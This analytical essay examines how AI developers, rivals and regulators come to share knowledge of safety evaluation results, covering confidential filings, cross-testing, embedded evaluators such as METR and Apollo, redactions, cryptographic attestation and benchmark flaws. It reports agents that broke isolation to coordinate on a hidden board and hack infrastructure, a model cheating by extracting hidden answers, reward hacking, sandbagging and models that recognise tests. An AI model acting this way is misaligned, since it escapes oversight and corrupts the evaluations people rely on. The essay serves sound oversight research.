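People outside the Forum sometimes learn that companies are sharing something without learning what it is. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models by training new ones on their outputs. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told journalists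 in September 2026 that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks, but gave no details. Anyone who followed the news could then know that the three companies were talking, but could not learn anything about their models from it.

Competition law is one reason for keeping such exchanges narrow. According to InfoCom, lawyers have warned that coordination between the largest developers could count as an illegal restriction of output. Felstead argues that fear of a case can deter companies from working together on safety, even if that fear has little basis in law.

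### Testing each other's models

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results of tests each had run on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

Each company found weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 readily complied with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks, design biological weapons and make drugs, but it judged o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed complex instructions well, but were more prone than its own models to certain jailbreaks. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. Both companies stressed that the tests were artificial, and Anthropic said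 that its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models in tasks with external tools.

In our example, B would now be testing A's model, so B might learn E before A does and wouldn't have to take A's word for it. Once both companies publish, the first three conditions very probably hold between them. It would be strange for a company to take part in such an exercise and not read what its main rival had written about its models, and each company knows this about the other. R is in a weaker position because, although it can read the reports, neither company can tell whether it has.

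So the 2025 exercise informed rivals better than a confidential filing would have, and informed everyone else better than a private exchange would have. But its coverage was limited. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports that Anthropic's tests didn't include GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and that earlier the same month Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use. Tests like these can happen only while both companies are willing to give each other access.

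A binding contract would make access more dependable. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had come close to signing one. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, says that the talks are continuing and the terms could still change. Each company would get access to the other's commercially available models and promise not to keep the data it collected.

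Under these terms, B still couldn't discover E before A released its model, when E would be most useful to B. The terms Rai lists also don't include a promise to publish. If the companies kept their findings to themselves, the exercise would become another private exchange, and R would know less than it could have in 2025.

### Joint tests by governments

So far R has been a single regulator, but A and B may answer to different governments. Call the testing institute in A's country R1 and the one in B's country R2. If R1 tests A's model and sends R2 a report, the two face the usual questions about whether it arrived and was read. If they test the model together and find E, they avoid most of these questions because each is there when the other finds out, like Ann and Bob looking at the corrected film listing side by side.

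How the institutes divide the work affects who knows what. Suppose R1 tests for hacking skills, R2 tests for knowledge of biological weapons, and both send their figures to a coordinator. Only the coordinator then knows both sets of results. R1 and R2 will share that knowledge only once the coordinator sends the combined results to both and each can see that the other has received them. A meeting where they go through the figures together would also achieve this, with less doubt about whether each has seen them.

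Either way, B is left out until somebody publishes E. R2 could brief B in private, but then A wouldn't know that B knew, and R1 might not either. If a government privately warned its own developer, more people would know E, but E would be no closer to being common knowledge among them.

The international network that Britain's AI Security Institute describes works on evaluation methods. Agreement on methods would make it easier for members to interpret one another's results, but wouldn't by itself ensure that they received them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses, and the exchange of risk information across borders was among the clearest gaps. The assessment may have missed confidential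 arrangements between governments, but this matters less here because a developer or regulator can't rely on an arrangement it has never heard of.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch their own standards organisation, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that some of the planners doubt the Center has enough resources, and that nobody has settled whether the new organisation should run tests itself or how the two would divide the work. If they test separately, one set of results could go to the industry and another to the government, and A, B and R would need a way to tell who had seen which.

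### Publishing a report with the model

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe what the model can do and how they tested it. Under SB 53, a system card can serve as the required transparency report if it summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played. The developer must publish it "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, but may leave out some sensitive material. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

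A public document is like the loudspeaker in that anyone can read it and everyone knows this. But the participants in the experiment couldn't help hearing the loudspeaker, and people have to choose to open a system card and then find the relevant passage.

Suppose A mentions E once, deep in a long report. B and R each have an independent 80% chance of noticing it, and all three parties know these odds. If both notice it, B is 80% sure that R has seen it, and R is 80% sure that B has. A can't tell who has read what, so it gives only a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance that both have seen it. E is therefore common 0.64-belief. If a joint action by all three required each to be two-thirds sure of the others, as in the pause game, this would fall just short, even though everyone knows E. If A put E on the first page and the chance of noticing it rose to 95%, the figure would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%,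 which is above the two-thirds threshold.

The way results are presented can also give people a reason to read them. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* summarises results that the testing company Gray Swan published in December 2026 for models from several developers. One test measured how often models got a high score by exploiting gaps in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Each company has an interest in finding its own name in such a ranking and can expect the others to look for theirs. A ranking is therefore more likely to satisfy the second and third conditions than the same figures scattered across several companies' system cards.

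Revisions cause a different problem. Suppose A publishes a report on Monday that puts its model below T, and B reads it that day. On Wednesday A finds a mistake and corrects the page to say the model has passed T. R reads the corrected version on Thursday. Both have read "A's report", and each may assume the other read the same version. B now believes that the model is safe and that R thinks so too. R knows E and may believe that B knows it. Ann and Bob had the same problem with the early and late editions of their newspaper, although a newspaper prints which edition it is.

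Stelling and colleagues found a similar problem in the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Some commitments had become weaker from one version to the next, and without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders couldn't easily tell a reasonable update from a retreat from a commitment. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But A could raise T on 1 June and publish the change on 30 June, and for most of the month B would be relying on a threshold that A no longer used. The rule also covers only frameworks, not corrections to a system card.

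One could reply that all this asks too much of publication. Perhaps B and R don't need to have read the report, as long as everyone knows where and when it appeared. Suppose A releases its model on 1 June. B competes with A for customers and can hardly miss the release, and R can hardly miss it either. Both know that A had to publish its results by that day, and that they would be on A's website. The release itself can then be a basis:

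1. The release has happened.
2. A, B and R all know that it has.
3. Each can tell that the others know, since nobody in the business could fail to notice.
4. Each can infer from it that A's results are available, and knows that the others can infer this too.

The availability of the results can be common knowledge among all three, as long as they can count on A to obey the law. E can't become common knowledge in this way, because nobody can tell from the release whether the model passed T.

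Common knowledge of availability is still useful. A has to expect that B and R may know E, and R can't credibly claim later that it had no way of finding out. Reading such reports is part of R's job, which gives B the kind of reason that Lewis's account requires to be fairly confident that R knows E.

But B may need to know what R actually believes. If B will hold back its own model only when it expects R to restrain A, it isn't enough that R could have read the report. The reply therefore holds for the fact that a report exists and for a headline result that everyone can expect the others to look up, but not for a detail that a busy official could miss. A could solve most of this problem by putting threshold results at the top of the report and dating each version, and R could solve the rest by announcing that it had read those results.

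The table below applies the first three conditions to each channel, where the situation is A's disclosure of E. It assumes that the governments in a joint test don't publish their findings.

| Channel | Who gets E | 1. When does the situation obtain? | 2. Do A, B and R all know that it obtains? | 3. Does it show each that the others know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing under SB 53 | A and R | Usually every three months, if A's internal-use assessment covers E | No. B knows only that A must file something | Only A and R |
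| Private exchange through the Forum | A and B, if both are members | When A chooses to share E | No. R is outside | A and B, if members can see who else receives E |
| Testing each other's models and publishing | A, B and anyone who reads the reports | When both companies agree to it, so far only for released models | A and B do. R does if it reads the reports | A and B, but neither can be sure about R |
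| Joint government test, unpublished | The institutes, and A if they tell it | When the institutes agree to it and get access | No. B is outside | Only those who took part or heard the results together |
| System card or transparency report | Anyone who reads far enough | At release | All three know that a report exists, but may not know that it contains E | For the report's availability, yes. For E, only with some probability |

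## What audit access adds

Filings, posts to the Forum and system cards all rest on A's own account of its tests. Even rivals and governments that test A's model may see little of how A trained it or how A's staff use it. An embedded evaluator works inside A, so it can check A's account and study a model long before its release.

Some risks are hard to detect without audit access. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's new assessors, argues that tests of a finished model can't settle whether it is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Apollo wants outsiders to examine the training as well, including earlier versions of the model, the behaviour that training rewarded, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

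Audit access directly informs only the evaluator. Suppose an embedded evaluator discovers that A's newest model has passed T and tells A's managers. A and the evaluator may then have common knowledge of E, but B and R have learned nothing. When the evaluator publishes a report, it makes public only its claim that the model has passed T. B can infer E from that claim only if B trusts the evaluator, and can reach level 2 only if B also knows that R trusts the evaluator.

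Suppose B trusts the evaluator completely but thinks there is only a 60% chance that R does. After reading the report, B is sure of E but only 60% sure that R believes it. If B holds back its own model only when it is at least two-thirds sure that R will restrain A, B will not hold it back. An evaluator's reputation therefore matters separately from its competence. B and R can each expect the other to have heard of a well-known evaluator, but an equally good, obscure one might convince both of them without either expecting the other to be convinced.

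An evaluator's independence also affects how much others trust its results. Reuters reported that experts were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Evaluators can partly address this with their own rules. Apollo Research, for example, bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from helping to evaluate it.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic gave the six METR staff company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

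METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators can see | Whether they can publish |
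|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what an employee can see | Much as in the second tier |

An evaluator's right to publish affects what B and R can learn from its silence. If SecureBio publishes nothing, they can't tell whether it found nothing or Anthropic withheld approval. Anthropic can't block METR's reports this way, so B and R can learn more from METR's silence, but only if everyone knows when to expect a report. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. If E had first appeared in reviews like these, B and R might have waited two months or more for it.

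Reports differ on how the terms treat customer data, privileged information and some architecture details. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an early version of the Reuters story, said that Anthropic could redact them, while the later version says that they are off limits to METR. METR can tell readers whether redacted material it has seen matters to the conclusions, but nobody outside Anthropic can do so for material that METR never sees.

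Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against Anthropic, since large banks get whole teams of examiners and rotating staff. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the material. The comparison is also weak because bank examiners report to a regulator, whereas R learns of METR's findings only when METR publishes them or tells R directly.

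### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's November agreements were narrower than the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Apollo's is the one with the most published detail, much of which Mowshowitz quotes:

- **Team and length.** Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months.
- **Subject.** They will assess whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developer's control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
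- **Reports.** Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess.
- **Redaction.** OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.
- **Conversations with staff.** Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

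UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create security risks or expose intellectual property. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest candidates.

Under the attestation rule, what readers learn from an employee's statement depends on whether OpenAI confirms it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model did something alarming in an internal test, and Apollo finds no other evidence of it. If OpenAI attests to the statement, readers have the company's word for it, which is better than an anonymous remark. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal. Everyone then knows that an employee said something OpenAI wouldn't confirm, but B and R can't tell whether it was false, trivial or serious.

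The other three assessors have different terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and, according to Mowshowitz, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. According to ITPro, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

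Critics compared this with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. The magazine Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

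Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. All three had been closely involved with an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz says the ostensible reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information with outside safety collaborators. He thinks the dismissals could make other employees more reluctant to talk to assessors, whether or not they were justified.

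OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right that these terms fall short of employee-like access. A narrow assessment can still be useful to B and R if its limits are plain. If Apollo reports that it found no attempts at subversion in the models and months it examined, everyone can know exactly that. But B may mistake the report for a verdict on OpenAI as a whole, or fear that R will. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is what B most needs to know if it is waiting to see whether a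 rival will respect a threshold.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what outsiders can find with limited access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had found a way to communicate on a shared message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. It seems they were mainly trying to understand the automated scorer grading them on a cybersecurity test.

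Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They took no payment from OpenAI, but accepted free use of its models worth about $400,000. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July. It invited them back for two more days in early August, after they raised questions about how it had assembled the data. It invited them again in mid-August, when it gave them a more complete set of transcripts.

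In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Cotra said that the team's view of the incident changed substantially over the six days, and that only on the last day did they understand the complex way the agents organised themselves. If the team had published after the first visit, everyone could have ended up sharing a mistaken picture of the incident.

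OpenAI let the team study the agents' logs only in its offices, and eventually shared more than 1,000 extremely long transcripts. The investigators couldn't read them all in the time available, so they relied heavily on AI, especially GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacks. Wijk said the AI often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning too readily in its analysis. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the report says the team noticed no lies from GPT-5.6 Sol but wasn't confident that it would have caught them.

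The investigation was also narrow. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the team reviewed were from 7 July or later. It excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the break-in at OpenAI was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. OpenAI's own report, released at the same time, covered the whole two months in less depth.

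The two reports made far more public than a confidential filing would have. OpenAI's rivals and regulators could read both and expect one another to do so, since the incident was already famous. OpenAI had also supported the publication of the outside report, which would have made it hard for the company to dispute the main facts later. However, readers had only the company's account of the later break-in.

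The distinction in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies here. The investigators had access to the transcripts on the day they received them, but they had evidence only once they had worked out what the transcripts showed, and B and R had none until the report appeared. Access still matters, because the team understood the incident better each time OpenAI gave it more time and data. METR wants more of both. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

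### What a redaction hides

When a developer redacts the evidence for a conclusion, readers have to rely on the evaluator's word, so it matters a great deal whether the report states that evidence is missing.

Marking a redaction still leaves B without the evidence, but it protects B from a false belief about what everyone has seen. Suppose the evaluator writes that A's model has passed T, and A removes two pages of evidence. If the report marks the gap, A, B and R all know that two pages are missing, and each knows that the others know. B also knows that R can't check the conclusion from the published report, so R must either trust the evaluator or have seen the evidence elsewhere. If A removes the pages without marking the gap, B may think that it has read the whole case and that R has judged the same case, while A and the evaluator know that pages are missing.

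B may also draw conclusions from the redaction itself. Suppose B thinks it equally likely that A's model is above or below T, and the report's conclusion is among the parts that A has removed. If B expects A to redact one report in five when the model is below T but three in five when it is above, the probability that the model is above T rises to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%.

Rules that fix the grounds for redaction in advance weaken this inference. If A can redact only trade secrets, and does so equally often whether the news is good or bad, a reader learns nothing about T from the redactions. Strict rules therefore benefit A too, because it can protect a secret without appearing to hide a danger.

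Evaluators can disclose that information was redacted and also say whether it mattered to their conclusions. The report on the Hugging Face break-in opens by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where explicitly noted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has a similar statement covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had all given METR access to their most capable internal models. If METR includes such a statement in every report, readers could take its absence as a warning that something important may have been redacted.

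The statement covers only what the evaluator saw and then had to leave out, not what the developer never showed the evaluator or excluded from the scope. A reader who saw only the statement at the top of the Hugging Face report might think nothing important was missing, even though the agents' break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure was missing.

A report with no redactions can still rest on hidden evidence, so counting redactions can mislead readers about how much they can check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) discusses part of Anthropic's February risk report, which had no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see. It summarised the survey's results, and METR had seen some of the other evidence through earlier work with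 the company. METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

A few weeks later, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses both the report's argument and the redactions.

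Disputes over redactions can also inform readers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review, published by Anthropic, in which a Claude model evaluated one of the company's risk assessments. According to the review, Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment and could have published a more abstract account. A Claude model is hardly an independent reviewer, as the review acknowledged, but B and R now know that the incident exists and can ask about it. An objection from METR would carry more weight, and the prospect of one gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly.

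### Whether companies respond to findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined how often there is public evidence that developers act on evaluators' findings. It identified 1,120 distinct findings about leading models in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

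The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards in developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had publicly described it and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

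Developers may have acted on some of the findings in this 86%. A company that fixed a problem quietly, or announced a fix without mentioning the evaluator, would still count as not having responded. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how much safer evaluations have made the models.

It is a better measure of what rivals and regulators can know, because they are in much the same position as the Belfer researchers. Suppose an evaluator publishes E, and A adds safeguards that remove the danger but doesn't announce them. B and R still believe that the model is dangerous and that A has done nothing. B may decide that A's thresholds mean little and stop respecting its own thresholds. If A responded publicly and the evaluator then checked that response, B would have much better grounds for restraint.

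Governments also rarely acted on the findings. The Belfer researchers found signs that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. They suggest borrowing the formal procedures that industries such as food, drugs and transport use to respond to findings and follow them up.

The study can't show whether embedded evaluators will do better, since it ends in August 2026, before either company announced its new terms. METR is in a good position to check fixes at Anthropic because it can publish findings on the company's safety practices. Checking fixes would be harder for an outside evaluator that tests a model once and leaves.

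### Proving a result without a witness

A can also use cryptography to share a result while keeping the evidence secret. This gives B and R something they can check for themselves, so they don't have to trust an evaluator.

One method relies on secure hardware. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the owner of the machine can't normally read or alter. A test would work like this:

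1. A and the evaluator agree on a program that loads the model, asks the test questions and calculates a score.
2. A supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the questions, both in encrypted form, so neither sees the other's secrets.
3. The chip runs the program and produces a signed statement, called an attestation. This contains the score and digital fingerprints of the program, the model and the questions.
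4. B and R check the signature against a public key from the chip's manufacturer.

The attestation is evidence that this model got this score on these questions. Producing it takes little extra computing. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports that Nvidia's secure mode slowed language models by less than 7% for most typical queries, and hardly at all for the larger models.

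B and R still have to trust the manufacturer and whoever has the machine. In 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to steal secret keys from secure Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the server and could use stolen signing keys to forge attestations. If A owns the server, A has the most to gain from a false score and the best opportunity to produce one. Running the test in somebody else's data centre would reduce this risk.

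Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on trustworthy hardware. To produce one, A publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without revealing them. Then A runs the test and computes a mathematical proof that a model with exactly those weights gave the stated answers. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) shows how to combine such proofs into a certificate that a private model reached a stated score.

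These proofs take far more computation to produce. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters, while running the pass normally takes about a second. The proof was under 200 kilobytes. A model makes a separate pass for every word or part of a word it writes, and proving 1,000 passes at 15 minutes each would take more than ten days on one machine. This is far too slow for tests in which an agent works on a task for hours, although later methods may be faster.

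Neither method shows that the test measured the right thing. A could prove the score of an older model while its staff use a more capable one. It could also run the test ten times and publish the best result, unless it had to register each attempt in advance. A model that deliberately underperforms would get a genuine certificate for a misleading score. A certificate also covers only the questions the testers thought to ask, so B and R could not have learned from a cybersecurity score that 1,200 agents were exchanging messages on a hidden board.

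Proofs also don't entirely remove the need for a trusted witness. Few officials at R could check a zero-knowledge proof, so R would rely on experts, and B would have to know that R trusted them. But anyone with the right training could serve as an expert, including people B and R choose separately, and the experts wouldn't need access to A. An embedded evaluator could then concentrate on what the proof doesn't establish, such as whether the fingerprint in the certificate matches the model A's staff are using.

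## Whether everyone draws the same conclusion from a result

Even if A, B and R have all read a report, and each knows that the others have, they may come away with different beliefs about the model. The report would then fail the fourth condition for a basis, the one that includes Lewis's shared standards of inference. A report can meet this condition for one conclusion and fail it for another. Suppose an official tells A, B and R, in one room, that A's newest model completed 80% of the tasks in a test of hacking skill. Three facts might then become common knowledge:

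1. The official has reported a score of 80%.
2. The model did complete 80% of the tasks.
3. The model is good at hacking.

The three parties gain common knowledge of the report just by hearing the official. To have common knowledge of the score, they must also trust whoever ran the test and know that the others do. To have common knowledge of the property, they must also accept the test as a good measure of hacking skill and know that the others do.

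So far, E ("A's newest model has passed T") has meant both that the model got a passing score and that it has the property T is meant to test for. One can be true without the other, because most developers' thresholds concern dangerous abilities and a test only produces a score.

### One model with several scores

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that it completes half the time. But Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, and METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model on the same set-up. Sol's time horizon depends on how one counts these attempts:

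| How cheating counts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, with those attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

Counting cheating as failure may hide tasks that Sol could have solved honestly, while counting it as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks, and the interval then runs from under two working days to more than five working years.

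METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Suppose T is a time horizon of 50 hours. Even if A, B and R had common knowledge of all three figures, A could maintain that the model is far below T while R maintains that it is above.

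They could also disagree about what the cheating means. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and disclosed such overt misbehaviour, because this suggests that the company would notice something worse. But METR also said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. So if A's next model cheated far less, B could take this as progress, while R could take it as a reason to investigate further.

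Scores can also vary with the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that the model's best score on the same games was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

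OpenAI had objected to the standard harness before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company argues that tests should use the settings people use in its products. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a way to compare every company's models on the same terms. Both aims are sensible, and ARC Prize now publishes labeled scores for both setups.

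The labels are easily left out. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people then compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as did TNW's own launch coverage. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement was still very large, but readers could easily have overestimated it and expected everyone else to share their estimate.

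### Tests with faulty tasks

Clear labels don't help if the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, with automatic checks that decide whether a model has solved each one. OpenAI published the set in 2024 but has stopped reporting scores on it, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. One problem's checks required a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

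That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. If nobody could solve them honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, hardly more than the 80.9% that the best model had already reached. But every leading model that OpenAI examined had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, which can raise scores. Because these two flaws push scores in opposite directions, readers can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a few points.

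OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The leading models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passed every sound task and failed every broken one would score only about 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

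A model could have passed by guessing what the hidden checks required, or because some checks were too lax to catch an incomplete solution. Some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason.

### Models that recognise a test

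A test with sound tasks can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. A score describes what a model did during the test, but A, B and R mostly care about what it will do elsewhere. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability or behave better than usual. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that such a model might also behave worse, because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

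Li and colleagues, who include staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them to tell which were which. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best. The study covers models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not those released in the autumn, such as GPT-6 Astra.

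A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so developers also count how often models mention being tested without being asked. These measures can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites results from the AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. The rate at which the models identified tests when asked after an interaction rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the rate at which they mentioned unprompted that they were being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who saw only the unprompted figures might conclude that evaluation awareness was declining.

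It is hard to detect that a model has recognised a test if the model doesn't mention it. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model that revealed when it recognised a test but didn't discuss this in its reasoning. They tried several existing methods for reading a model's internal workings, and none reliably detected the recognition.

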